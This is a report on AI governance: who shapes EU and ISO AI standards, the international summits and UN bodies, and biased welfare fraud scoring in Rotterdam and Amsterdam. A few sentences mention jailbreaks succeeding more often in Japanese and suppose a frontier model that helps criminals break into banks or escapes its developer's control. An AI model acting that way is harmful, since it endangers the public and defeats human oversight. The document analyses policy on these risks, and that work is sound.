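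SC 42 also influences European standards, since JTC 21 took eight of its first 11 published documents from ISO and IEC. But harmonised standards have to match the AI Act, so JTC 21 departs from the international texts where the legal effect is greatest, as it did with EN 18286. A Kenyan engineer who improved the international standard on quality management would have had little influence on the European one, even if Kenya later modelled its own law on the AI Act.

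Countries with the right to vote also don't necessarily write the text. Corporate Europe Observatory found no figures on participation in ISO more recent than a 2004 study, in which industry and consultants made up half the participants and NGOs 3%. Its sources said SC 42 was made up almost entirely of big technology companies. In early 2025 a vice-president of Huawei's research arm chaired SC 42, and employees of Huawei, Fujitsu and NVIDIA led some of its working groups. The chair was Chinese, so the leadership wasn't only Western, but none of these companies comes from Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean or the Pacific islands. An institute in one of those places would need to send experts to several groups at once to match these companies. However, SC 42 held its April 2025 plenary in Delhi, which made attendance cheaper for Indian experts.

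Consumer and worker organisations have even less access to SC 42. The four organisations that EU law recognises don't automatically get a place on it, and taking part in both committees would roughly double their costs. At a summit in Seoul in December 2025, ISO, IEC and the UN's telecommunications agency ITU promised to build a more inclusive community around AI standards and to study how standards affect human rights, according to ISO's *International Organizations align at International AI Standards Summit* (2025).

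### Expertise against representation

The standard-setters' best argument is that the work needs people who know how AI systems are built. The European Commission says that turning legal duties into specifications takes highly technical skills and industry expertise, and that companies are the main users of the resulting standards. Without that expertise, a standard could require a bias test that nobody can run, which would protect no one. The Commission also rejects applying the rules for its own expert groups to JTC 21. Those rules require experts to declare that they have no conflict of interest, which would shut out every company that provides AI systems.

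The dispute over risk shows the limits of this argument. According to the expert who sat on both committees, nobody in SC 42 challenged the organisational definition of risk until JTC 21 had to apply it to a law about people's rights. SC 42 had plenty of engineers but lacked people who would ask whose risk the standard meant, which is also a kind of expertise. A rule requiring experts to disclose their employers, and consultants their clients, would not exclude anyone from the committees. The Commission's main response to that proposal is that someone would have to assess the effect on CEN and CENELEC's business model.

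The European Commission's other defence, in its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025), is that anyone can register through a national institute, but few civil society groups do. The British committee had two civil society members out of 89. The Commission's *NSBs peer-review (including SMEs and civil society inclusiveness)* (2024) reports that eight of the 14 member states that answered a 2024 survey had no contact person to help small firms, civil society or academics take part in national standards work. Fees and unpaid hours explain part of the gap, though some groups may also have decided that their time is better spent lobbying Parliament.

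Consensus gives a small group some power, because the committee has to deal with its objections instead of outvoting them. In late 2025 the experts on the risk management standard were completing a review of more than 400 requests to reconsider earlier decisions. CEN and CENELEC have also made this committee more open than usual, with a public website and a newsletter that has about 500 subscribers. But consensus favors those who can keep attending until the last meeting, and delegations in which industry is strong cast the final vote.

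Corporate Europe Observatory took its complaint to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU bodies. On 25 November 2026 Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho found no maladministration. She concluded in *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (European Ombudsman, 2026) that the Commission reviews the standards properly before approving them and is working to increase civil society's participation, but she encouraged it to press the standards bodies for more openness. In October the Commission had proposed a new law on standardisation. According to Prompt Media's *Comisia Europeană propune reducerea de la șase la patru ani* (2026), the law would strengthen the duty of European and national standards bodies to involve small firms, civil society, academics and public authorities, and would cut the average time to write a standard from about six years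 to four. Parliament and the Council still have to consider it. Unless the new duties come with funding, a shorter timetable could make it harder for a trade union or consumer group with one or two experts to keep up.

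## Who takes part in international AI governance, from Bletchley to Bridgetown

Countries outside Europe have no vote on the EU's AI standards, but their governments can try to influence AI rules through international talks. In *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI looked at membership in seven international AI initiatives. Seven countries belonged to all of them, and 118 of the UN's 193 member states belonged to none.

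### What the count of 7 and 118 measures

The advisory body's sample consisted of:

- the AI principles of the OECD, a club of mostly rich democracies, and of the G20 group of large economies, both from 2019
- a 2022 declaration by ministers of the Global Partnership on AI
- a 2023 statement by ministers of the G7, a group of seven rich democracies
- the declarations from the AI summits at Bletchley in 2023 and Seoul in 2024
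- the group that drafted the Council of Europe's AI convention between 2022 and 2024.

A country counted as a party if its government had endorsed the text or, for the convention, belonged to the drafting group.

Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States were the only countries that belonged to all seven initiatives. The sample included a G7 statement, which only G7 members could endorse, so no other country could have belonged to all seven. Two other countries belonged to the remaining six, so the count would have been nine without the G7 statement.

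Removing the G7 statement from the sample would not change the count of 118 countries that belonged to none of the initiatives, because every G7 member also belonged to the others. The count does depend on excluding UN texts. The General Assembly unanimously adopted a resolution on safe and trustworthy AI in March 2024, and including it would have put every member state in at least one initiative. The advisory body also left out regional initiatives, such as the African Union's, and did not count a country as a party just because it belonged to the EU or the African Union.

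These exclusions suited a UN body that later recommended new talks at the UN, but they are defensible, because a government has much less say when it votes for a general resolution than when it has a place in a drafting group. The regional pattern is also too strong to be an accident of the sample.

| UN regional group | Member states | Party to none of the seven | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 54 | 48 | 89% |
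| Asia and the Pacific | 54 | 44 | 81% |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 33 | 25 | 76% |
| Eastern Europe | 23 | 1 | 4% |
| Western Europe and others | 29 | 0 | 0% |

However, a country's membership in these initiatives is a poor guide to how well its people are protected. Japan belongs to all seven, yet jailbreaks succeeded more often in Japanese than in English in the institutes' joint test. The advisory body gives better evidence that exclusion matters. It lists some regions' priorities that got little room on the major initiatives' agendas: access to computing power, control of training data, discrimination against marginalised groups and the use of AI in war.

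The advisory body expected its analysis to be out of date within months, but the count, which describes the first half of 2024, is still in use. In October 2025 the World Economic Forum's *The UN has moved to close the gap in AI governance* repeated that seven countries are parties to "all the current significant" global initiatives, without mentioning the sample. By then the UN had created two bodies open to every region. People probably still cite the count because it is easy to remember and supports the case for those bodies.

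### The summits from Bletchley to New Delhi

The best-known talks outside the UN are the AI summits, each hosted by a different government. At the first summit, held at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, 28 nations supported a joint declaration, according to Digital Watch's *The Bletchley Declaration on AI Safety*. The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) shows that their agenda was the risk from frontier AI. The advisory body calls this kind of selectivity understandable at an early stage, when governments are still experimenting and differ in how comfortable they are with the technology.

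The summits' agenda changed with the hosts. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, criticises the February 2025 Paris summit for turning from safety to "boosterism" and for exposing deep divisions between governments. In February 2026 India became the first developing country to host a summit in the series, in New Delhi, where companies made their pledge to develop tests for under-represented languages.

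In New Delhi, the head of the American delegation, Michael Kratsios, said that the United States "totally" rejects global governance of AI, according to AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026). IANS's *US rejects global AI governance, pushes sovereign stack at Delhi summit* (2026) reports that he instead offered other countries "sovereign AI" built on American technology. A government that accepted might get good systems quickly, but it would depend on American suppliers and on decisions in Washington, such as the June order that cut off foreign users of Anthropic's newest models. India had gained the role of host, but the country with the most advanced AI companies was no longer interested in common rules.

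### The UN scientific panel

The General Assembly created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance in August 2025, when it adopted the resolution *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) without a vote. It asked the panel for a yearly summary report, plus thematic briefs when the panel thinks them necessary. The panel's members elect two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country. The first co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines.

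UN agencies reviewed more than 2,600 candidates before Secretary-General António Guterres proposed the panel's 40 members, according to the Inquirer. IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI* lists two members each from the United States and Germany and one each from Senegal, Uganda, Pakistan and the small Caribbean state of Saint Kitts and Nevis, among others. Places on the panel are therefore spread far more evenly than those in the seven sampled initiatives.

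In February 2026 the General Assembly appointed the panel's members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining, according to a UN record. Another 72 member states did not vote. America's European allies, Russia and China all voted in favour, Newsday reported. The American delegate objected to the "nontransparent" selection and said that her country would not cede authority over AI to bodies that authoritarian governments might influence. The panel only collects evidence and has no authority over AI.

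That mandate also limits what a developing country gains from having an expert on the panel. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that the co-chairs deliberately made no policy recommendations because they thought doing so would politicise the panel's evidence. The members can still influence which problems governments treat as documented. In November the panel published a brief on building countries' capacity, which promotes testing AI systems in local languages, a subject the advisory body had found missing from earlier agendas.

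### The Global Dialogue in Geneva

The Global Dialogue first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, and sources differ on how many people and countries took part. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* gives the co-chairs' figures of more than 3,000 participants and delegations from 163 countries. *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit* (2026), from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), reports over 4,200 participants from more than 170 countries, while Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) reports 2,200 from over 100. By any of these counts, the meeting was much wider than Bletchley.

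Guterres has said that 111 of the countries in Geneva had never taken part in any discussion on AI, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework* (2026). This can't be literally true, because the General Assembly had already discussed and adopted resolutions on AI. ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, had also held a meeting on AI governance in July 2025 that drew participants from around 170 countries, though these included company representatives and researchers as well as officials (Al Mesmar and Bouverot, *2025 AI Governance Dialogue Co-Chairs Statement*, 2025). Guterres may have meant that 111 governments had never joined an international forum specifically about AI.

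The figure is close to 118, so it might come from comparing the attendance list with the advisory body's count. But that would mean only 52 of the 75 countries with experience of earlier initiatives sent a delegation, which seems low. The news accounts give no method, so the figure is best read as a sign that many governments were new to the subject.

Influence is harder to measure than attendance, but one way is to compare what developing countries asked for with what they got. In April, the Group of 77 (G77), the main bloc of developing countries at the UN, commented on the draft programme in its *Statement on behalf of the Group of 77 and China* (2026). The G77 noted that the programme left out the proposed global fund and AI's environmental effects. It also asked for travel support, interpretation, and a timetable without overlapping sessions, since many of its delegations are small.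 In Geneva, the *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) from the South Centre, an organisation of developing countries, added a demand to take part in setting standards and designing safety evaluations.

| Request | What had followed by the end of November 2026 |
|---|---|
| No overlapping sessions | The draft programme already avoided them |
| A discussion of environmental effects | No theme of its own in Geneva, but the scientific panel planned a brief |
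| Help to develop and govern AI, beyond access to it | The co-chairs' summary named this as an area of growing agreement |
| Money through a global fund | A target of about $3 billion, with no named donors |
| A part in setting standards and safety evaluations | A call for common approaches to testing, with no new seats or votes |

The G77 had some influence on the wording of the co-chairs' summary. According to the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, the co-chairs, from El Salvador and Estonia, concluded that countries need capacity as well as access, and called sustained investment essential. Both points match the bloc's position. But the summary is the co-chairs' own account of the discussion and commits no government to spending.

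Developing countries also had less control over the parallel events. On 2 July ITU launched an AI for Good Global Commission, which first met on 8 July. Its members, about 40 in all, include heads of state or government from countries such as Rwanda and Namibia, UN officials, and executives from Nvidia, Amazon and Microsoft. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?* that it has no members from civil society or academia. When someone asked Annalena Baerbock, then president of the UN General Assembly, how the Global South could get more than "a performative seat at the table", she replied that agreement among 193 states is almost impossible.

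Some rules may come from technical committees. Stokel-Walker describes how a Chinese state-backed academy is leading the development of a system for testing AI models, built on an ITU standard. A government that sends a minister to Geneva for two days but no engineers to the standards groups will have little say in what such a test measures.

### The September speeches and the Bridgetown summit

Global Issues reports that 135 leaders raised AI at the UN General Assembly in September 2026, up from three in 2017. The UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, told the journalist Mark Leon Goldberg that the figure for 2025 was close to 50. Bangladesh's foreign minister put the 2026 count lower, at 128 delegations, according to Dunya News' *Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance* (2026). He also chaired a Security Council session on AI, where the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic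 spoke. At the same session, the foreign minister of the Democratic Republic of Congo said that developing countries could not remain "mere users" of technologies designed elsewhere.

Two months later, Barbados and the UN co-hosted a Special Summit on AI Safety in Bridgetown. More than 250 people took part on 23 November. Gill said beforehand that the hosts did not intend to negotiate rules. He wanted to widen a debate that usually centres on a few American and Chinese laboratories, because risks also arise wherever people use AI without adequate safeguards or knowledge of local conditions.

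The summit ended with the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity. Guterres urged governments to develop, within a year, a multilateral framework for managing AI risks. It would include common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements, independent evaluation of advanced models, and support so that every country could apply the measures. He did not propose a single set of rules for all countries, according to WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026). Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that participants also proposed regional pools of graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that run AI, so that several countries could share a basic level of computing power.

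The money would come from a Global Fund for AI Capacity-Building that Guterres has proposed. The Berliner Zeitung reports that the hosts aim for initial pledges of about $3 billion but name no donors. That is about 1% of the $285.9 billion that private investors put into AI in the United States in 2025. Split equally among 118 countries, it would give each about $25 million. That could pay for a testing team and some translators for several years, which are needed to address the failures in Telugu and Hausa, but not for training a leading model.

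The Call to Action is a political appeal by the hosts. The Berliner Zeitung found no sign of commitments from Washington or Beijing, and it was unclear which governments would formally support the call. The appeal also needs a new sponsor, because Guterres leaves office at the end of December. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) points out that his successor can't abolish the Global Dialogue, which rests on a General Assembly resolution, but could give it less priority. The Dialogue has a mandate for only one more session, in New York in May 2027.

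Barbados chose what the summit discussed, which most small states don't get to do. Its prime minister, Mia Mottley, used the occasion to make two demands. She agreed that a laboratory should pay if its AI agent hacked a bank in Barbados, and that her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off access to a company's models in an emergency. She wants the switch to be a condition of purchase, which a government could write into its contracts without waiting for a treaty. But a country of fewer than 300,000 people has little bargaining power with the seller, so the demand would be stronger if a whole region made it.

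### What the United States, China and the Group of 77 want

The United States took part in Geneva at working level and spoke about adoption and growth. It prefers agreements that it leads, such as Pax Silica, a partnership to secure supplies of chips, AI and rare earths. Pax Silica had 24 signatories after its June summit, including Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, El Salvador and Panama, and Washington planned three awards under it of between $1 million and $50 million. According to Tanner and colleagues, many signatories mainly want reassurance that they will keep access to American frontier models. Joining gives such a country access to the models but no say in how they work.

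China presents itself as a partner to developing countries. Its ambassador in Geneva called for the UN to remain the main channel and said countries should be free to choose AI products without taking sides, according to the Chinese foreign ministry's *China's Permanent Representative to the United Nations Office at Geneva* (2026). China is also building its own World AI Cooperation Organization, which 29 countries signed up to found in July. At a discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise, speakers noted that the new body had few African members and no Western ones, and that China had helped other countries more through freely available models than through diplomacy.

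Neither the United States nor China has much reason to accept binding international limits. According to another Chatham House analysis, the United States can regulate its companies at home if it wishes, while China cannot accept inspections that would open confidential model weights to outsiders. China therefore gives up little by supporting the UN as a forum, as long as the UN can't inspect anything.

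The G77 wants money, technology and a permanent programme of capacity-building. In its Geneva statement, it called AI "first and foremost" a development issue and proposed judging the Dialogue by whether more developing countries gain knowledge, infrastructure, financing and technology. It also accepted the need for human oversight and safeguards against bias, provided that countries get help to apply them. It did not ask for binding limits on the leading developers. Even if all of its requests were granted, the companies whose decisions most affect G77 citizens would not have to change how they test or release models.

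### Safety first or access first

The organisers of the Geneva meeting received more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. In September, Finland and Norway launched a call for control of frontier models (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026, *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN*). The call, which 22 leaders backed at its launch, asks for tests before release, independent evaluation, common standards and the study of an international institution.

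The case for putting frontier risks first is that they cross borders. If a model helps criminals break into banks or escapes its developer's control, people in Malawi are exposed even if Malawi has bought nothing from that developer, and few of the poorest countries have incident response teams that could help. Only a few companies build such models, so a small number of governments could reduce the danger for everyone. Building expertise in 118 countries will take many years, and companies will keep developing frontier models in the meantime.

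Pakistan's foreign minister, Mohammad Ishaq Dar, said that his country took seriously the calls to pace frontier AI but that pacing "must not become a new form of gatekeeping". He feared that a few countries or companies would use it to control access to the technology. Nigeria's vice president, Kashim Shettima, was more hostile and refused to surrender his country's technological future "to paranoia". Argentina's president, Javier Milei, also objected, but he opposes giving any government the power to limit what others create, so an equal vote for poor countries would not satisfy him.

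Whether pacing AI development shuts out newcomers depends on its design. Suppose a leading laboratory trains models with 100 units of computing power and a newcomer in Pakistan uses 25. A ceiling of 100 units would stop the leader from using more and let the newcomer catch up. A rule that let developers at most double their computing power each year would preserve the leader's fourfold advantage if both grew at the limit. A licence that required $10 million of safety tests would add 1% to the cost of a billion-dollar project and 50% to the cost of a $20 million one.

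Supporters of pacing can reasonably reply to Pakistan that gatekeeping already exists. Anthropic chose the first users of Mythos, and the US government cut off foreign users of its successor, without asking any other government. An international institution could give Pakistan some say in decisions that companies and the United States now make alone.

Pakistan's side can answer that no such institution exists and that the United States rejects the idea. An agreement reached soon would probably be among companies and governments that already lead, and some of the calls for a slowdown come from them. Mediafax's *Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi* reports that the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI called for one in September. Countries that accept limits now in return for access later would have to trust promises like the $3 billion fund. Many of the best-documented harms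 to their citizens did not involve frontier models. Facebook's failures in Ethiopia involved ordinary ranking software and too few moderators.

The two sides are closer than their speeches suggest. Dar did not reject pacing, and the Bridgetown participants asked both for frontier models to stay under human control and for more investment in the Global South. Finland's transport and communications minister said the summit had heeded the Finnish and Norwegian call, according to Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety stresses need for human-centric and well-governed development*. It is still unsettled whether limits and support would arrive together. Governments could test this by letting the first limits take effect only after the first payments into the fund are made.

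### Unequal countries and unrepresented minorities

Many of these demands are made on behalf of the Global South, whose members differ greatly. *The Differentiated Global South* (Cai and Guan, 2026) sorts its countries into four types by their capabilities and priorities. India, Brazil, the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia can pursue their own rules and technology. Southeast Asian countries try to balance outside rules, most African Union members put development first, and Pacific and Caribbean island states depend heavily on frameworks that others write. Cai and Guan work at Fudan University in Shanghai and describe China's initiatives more warmly than American ones, but this doesn't weaken the distinctions between these groups.

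In Bridgetown, the Emirati minister presented Falcon, her country's own family of models, which includes one for the Emirati dialect (WAM, *Noura Al Kaabi participates in Bridgetown Special Summit on AI Safety*, 2026). Existing models serve speakers of Caribbean creoles much worse, according to Vukosi Marivate, a scientific panel member cited by the Berliner Zeitung. If the proposed fund paid out to whichever governments wrote the best applications, countries with experienced ministries would probably win most of it. Cai and Guan conclude that inclusion should mean the ability to evaluate models, regulate purchases and build datasets, and that it is easy to give a country a place on a list of signatories.

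Governments hold their countries' seats in international talks. Ethiopia's delegation to any UN meeting answers to the federal government, whose prime minister called Tigrayan forces "weeds" during the war. A Tigrayan who wanted Facebook to remove such posts could hardly rely on that delegation. The G77 wants member states to stay at the centre of the process, with full respect for national sovereignty. This protects small countries from large ones, but it does not help a minority against its own state.

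Civil society groups fill part of this gap. At Geneva, the Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance spoke for communities that supply labour, minerals and energy to the AI industry but have little influence over it, according to CADE's *Global South groups call for greater equity in international AI governance*. Global Network Initiative's report of a follow-up meeting records requests for more openness about how the Dialogue's agenda is set and for efforts to include affected communities beyond "symbolic participation". These groups also choose their own priorities, and an alliance with the time and money to attend meetings in Geneva may know little about a village in Tigray.

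Rich countries have the same problem. The UK has joined every initiative in the advisory body's sample and hosted the first summit. This gave Black and Asian Britons no say when police chiefs lowered the face search threshold, because the chiefs made that decision in a national policing body that no international forum oversees.

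## Welfare fraud scoring in the Netherlands and the objections of claimants

National and city governments also use software to decide which people on benefits to investigate. Rotterdam and Amsterdam tried this with welfare claimants. Amsterdam put its plan to a council of benefit recipients and their advocates, who advised the city in March 2022 to stop. The city still tested the system on real applicants in 2023, then abandoned it that November.

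### How past investigations shape a risk score

A risk-scoring model is trained on records of people whom investigators have already checked, each labelled as having broken the rules or not. It identifies traits that are more common among the rule-breakers and scores every current claimant on how closely they match. Officials then investigate the people with the highest scores, so a claimant can come under suspicion without doing anything unusual.

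The records depend on whom investigators chose to check. Lighthouse Reports' *A detailed explainer on what we did and how we did it* describes how Rotterdam picked people to check at random, through anonymous tips, and through yearly themes such as all the men in one postcode area. Random checks found a violation in about 21% of cases, but about half of the people in the model's training data had one.

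Suppose 21% of men and 21% of women break the rules. If a city checks 1,000 men at random and 1,000 women after tips, and half the tips prove right, it will record 210 violations by men and 500 by women. A model trained on these records will treat being a woman as a warning sign. Random checks of both sexes would reveal the mistake if the city analysed them separately from the checks prompted by tips, but Rotterdam combined the results of all its methods of choosing whom to check in one dataset.

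The labels can also be misleading, because Rotterdam counted honest mistakes as violations, including late reports of a change in someone's living situation. Claimants who read Dutch poorly are more likely to make such mistakes, so the model can learn to associate poor Dutch with fraud.

### The childcare benefits scandal

The most damaging Dutch case involved childcare benefit, which the national tax authority paid. In 2019 the public learned that the authority had used an algorithm to build fraud risk profiles. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a joint investigation by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw, reports that the authority wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud over six years, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. The accusations put families into debt and some into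 poverty, and the government resigned over them in 2021.

The Dutch Data Protection Authority criticised the model for using claimants' income and whether they were Dutch nationals. Amnesty International (2023) says a discriminatory algorithm contributed to the scandal, while Lighthouse Reports says it remains unclear how much the algorithm contributed.

The government's own criteria for recognising biased treatment concern what officials did after they had selected a parent. Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026) lists five:

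- stopping the benefit without an individual assessment
- demanding too many documents
- running a "zero tolerance" investigation
- failing to ask for information that was missing
- refusing or cutting the benefit over the slightest irregularity.

A fairer model would have selected fewer migrants for investigation, but requiring officials to ask for missing documents before stopping payments would have protected everyone the model selected.

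About 69,000 people applied for compensation, and the government has recognised more than 43,000 as victims. That number is not a count of people harmed by the algorithm, and some of it is disputed. In 2026 the newspaper NRC reported that at least 20,000 parents had received compensation wrongly. The state secretary, Sandra Palmen, said this was incorrect because the authority's records of letters it sent can't show what happened in a parent's case. She also refused to reassess anyone.

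Every recognised parent gets back the money that the authority wrongly reclaimed and receives at least €30,000 in total. The average is about €40,400, and the state had paid more than €1.7 billion by the end of 2025, according to answers published by the Eerste Kamer (2026), the Dutch senate. But Rijksoverheid's *Alle gedupeerde ouders hebben de integrale beoordeling doorlopen* (2026) reports that about 7,400 parents had objections pending in February.

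Parents who lost a home or a job can claim further compensation. By March 2026 about 3,300 had received it, according to Rijksoverheid's *Kabinet zet in op verder opschalen van aanvullende schaderoutes* (2026), and by June more than 20,000 had applied. The government wants to finish by the end of 2027. Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in* (2026) reported in September that one of the two main routes handles about 300 claims a month and needs to handle 675. Over the last 15 months before the deadline, it would handle about 4,500 claims at the current rate and about 10,000 at the required rate. The Council of State, which hears appeals against government decisions, concluded in June that fining the government for late decisions no longer works as an incentive.

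### What raised a person's score in Rotterdam

Rotterdam used its model from 2017 to 2021 to rank about 30,000 people on welfare. The model, which the consultancy Accenture helped build, used 315 pieces of information, including age, sex, neighbourhood, language skills and caseworkers' comments on a person's appearance. The city investigated an average of about 1,000 of the highest-ranked people each year.

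Lighthouse Reports obtained the model and, through a mistake by the city, its training data. The newsroom tested the model by comparing the scores of real groups, such as parents and non-parents, who may also differ in other ways. It also made two copies of the data, changed a single trait for everyone in one copy, and compared the scores.

| Trait | How much more likely the model was to rate the person high-risk | Comparison |
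|---|---|---|
| Struggling with Dutch | 2.2 times | Same people, only language skills changed |
| Financial problems | More than 2 times | Real groups |
| Having children | A little over 2 times | Real groups |
| Not having passed the Dutch language requirement | Almost 2 times | Real groups |
| Being a woman | 1.25 times | Same people, only sex changed |

Being young raised a claimant's score more than any other trait. The city's training data included only 52 people under 27, when about 880 would have matched their share of claimants.

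Characteristics that are not evidence of fraud could together raise a claimant's rank enough to risk investigation. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023), a joint investigation by WIRED and Lighthouse Reports, started with a typical 30-year-old man born in Rotterdam, who ranked 16,815th on a list where anyone above 27,000 risked investigation. Changing him to a woman raised the rank by 4,542 places. Adding two children, a recent break-up after a long relationship and trouble paying bills raised it by another 7,360, to 28,717.

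Some inputs made little sense. For example, the model recorded only whether a caseworker had written a comment, so "shows desire to achieve results" had the same effect as "shows no desire to achieve results". The city's own evaluation found the model only 50% better than random selection. If random checks found violations in 21 of 100 people, checks on 100 people chosen by the model would find violations in about 32, and the other 68 or so would be investigated needlessly.

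The tests show which groups the model rated as higher risk more often, but not whether it was wrong about them more often, because Rotterdam withheld the results of past investigations. The city accepted the findings of bias and said it had reached similar conclusions itself. It had changed the list of traits four times before suspending the model in 2021, after a critical outside review. The city later denied that it was working on a new version (Gemeente Rotterdam, 2023). Its advisory council on algorithms, the Algoritmeadviesraad, consists of academic experts and has no seats for claimants.

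### How Amsterdam designed Smart Check

Amsterdam knew about these failures when it developed its own model, Smart Check, from 2019. Caseworkers review every application for welfare and send doubtful ones to investigators, who can demand bank records, summon applicants and visit their homes unannounced. These investigations may delay payments, and by the city's figures, more than half of them found no wrongdoing.

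Smart Check was meant to take over caseworkers' first selection of whom to investigate. According to Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025), the aim was to keep people from falling into debt by having to repay excess benefits, rather than to catch as many fraudsters as possible. The city hoped to investigate fewer people but find more errors among them. It projected that this would spare up to 125 residents from debt collection and save the city €2.4 million a year.

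The model learned from 3,400 past investigations and used 15 traits, such as an applicant's assets, number of addresses and earlier benefits. The designers left out sex, nationality and age, and avoided stand-ins for them such as postcodes. They chose a type of model that shows how much each trait adds to a score. The model flagged applications that scored above 0.56 for investigation. According to *Researchworthiness*, the system's entry in the city's public Algorithm Register, one employee would check whether the flag was justified, another would investigate, and a third would decide on the benefit.

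### Four ways to measure fairness

Amsterdam had to decide what equal treatment meant before testing its welfare fraud model for bias. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* compares four measures of equal treatment for the first version of the model.

| Question | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| What share of all applicants did the model flag? | 34.6% | 53.0% |
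| What share of all applicants did it flag wrongly? | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| What share of applicants with nothing wrong did it flag? | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| What share of the applicants it flagged had nothing wrong? | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model looks biased against non-Dutch applicants on the first three measures and against Dutch applicants on the last. The city chose to equalise the second measure, the share of each group wrongly flagged, to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. The tests of British face searches used the third measure, the false positive rate.

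Correcting one measure of fairness can worsen another. The model wrongly flagged 177 of every 1,000 non-Dutch applicants and 137 of every 1,000 Dutch applicants. If the city had cut the non-Dutch figure to 137 without losing any correct flags, the two groups would have been equal on its chosen measure. But the share of flagged non-Dutch applicants who had nothing wrong would have fallen to 28%, widening the gap with Dutch applicants on that measure from about 6 points to 12. A non-Dutch applicant with nothing wrong would also still have faced a 34% chance of being flagged, against 26% for a Dutch applicant with nothing wrong.

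The measures conflict because, in these figures, about 47% of Dutch applicants and 60% of non-Dutch applicants deserved investigation. When these shares differ and the model is imperfect, equalising one measure generally leaves others unequal. Both percentages are uncertain because officials decided who deserved investigation, and the city admitted that this label was open to subjective interpretation.

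### Correcting the bias against migrants

The city ran the first model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was 30% more likely to wrongly flag non-Dutch applicants than Dutch ones, almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city also tested its caseworkers, which few governments do, and found that they more often wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals.

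The designers then reweighted the training data. Suppose 60 of 100 past cases involving non-Western applicants deserved investigation, compared with 50 of 100 involving Western applicants. If each of the 60 counts as five-sixths of a case and each of the other 40 as one and a quarter, half of the cases in each group deserve investigation in the weighted data. The model is then less likely to rely on traits that are more common among non-Western applicants. Amsterdam also adjusted the weights for Western applicants, in the opposite direction.

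The reweighting nearly closed the gap between Western and non-Western applicants, but it made the gap wider for full-time parents, whom the model already wrongly flagged more often than other people. An invented example shows how this can happen. A city has 1,000 honest applicants. Half are non-Western, and half of each nationality group are parents. 40% of non-Western applicants and 20% of Western ones have many addresses, while 45% of parents and 15% of others have an earlier benefit claim. The first model flags everyone with many addresses. After reweighting, it ignores addresses and flags everyone with an earlier claim.

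| Honest applicants | Wrongly flagged by the first model | Wrongly flagged after reweighting |
|---|---|---|
| 500 non-Western | 200 | 150 |
| 500 Western | 100 | 150 |
| 500 parents | 150 | 225 |
| 500 others | 150 | 75 |
| All 1,000 | 300 | 300 |

The bias by nationality disappears, but 75 more parents are wrongly flagged, and the total is unchanged. The city would not have noticed such an effect, because its bias analysis didn't look at whether applicants had children. It had some warning that corrections could fall short. According to CBS's *Research into fair and explainable algorithms*, a 2020 study at the city found that fairness formulas don't always work as promised, and that much depends on the quality of the original data.

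### The live pilot

In 2023 the city used the reweighted model on nearly 1,600 real applications, and the bias returned in the opposite direction. Women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch nationals were more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch nationals. So were applicants with children, compared with those without. Overcorrection might explain the reversal for nationality, but it can't easily explain the reversal for sex, because the designers had not tried to correct for sex.

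The size of the pilot makes these results uncertain. Suppose it had 800 men and 800 women, and the model wrongly flagged 9% of the men and 11% of the women, a relative difference of 22%. Chance would produce a gap at least that large nearly one time in five. If the model instead wrongly flagged 30% of the men and 36.6% of the women, the relative difference would be the same, but chance would produce a gap at least that large only about one time in 200.

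Lighthouse Reports found that the model mostly led to more investigations and was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved one. The city reported on openresearch.amsterdam that the model appeared to perform better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. According to Lighthouse Reports, the model fully replaced the caseworkers' selection during the pilot, so the city had no caseworker results from the same months for comparison. If so, the city's claim of better performance is based on a comparison with a different period.

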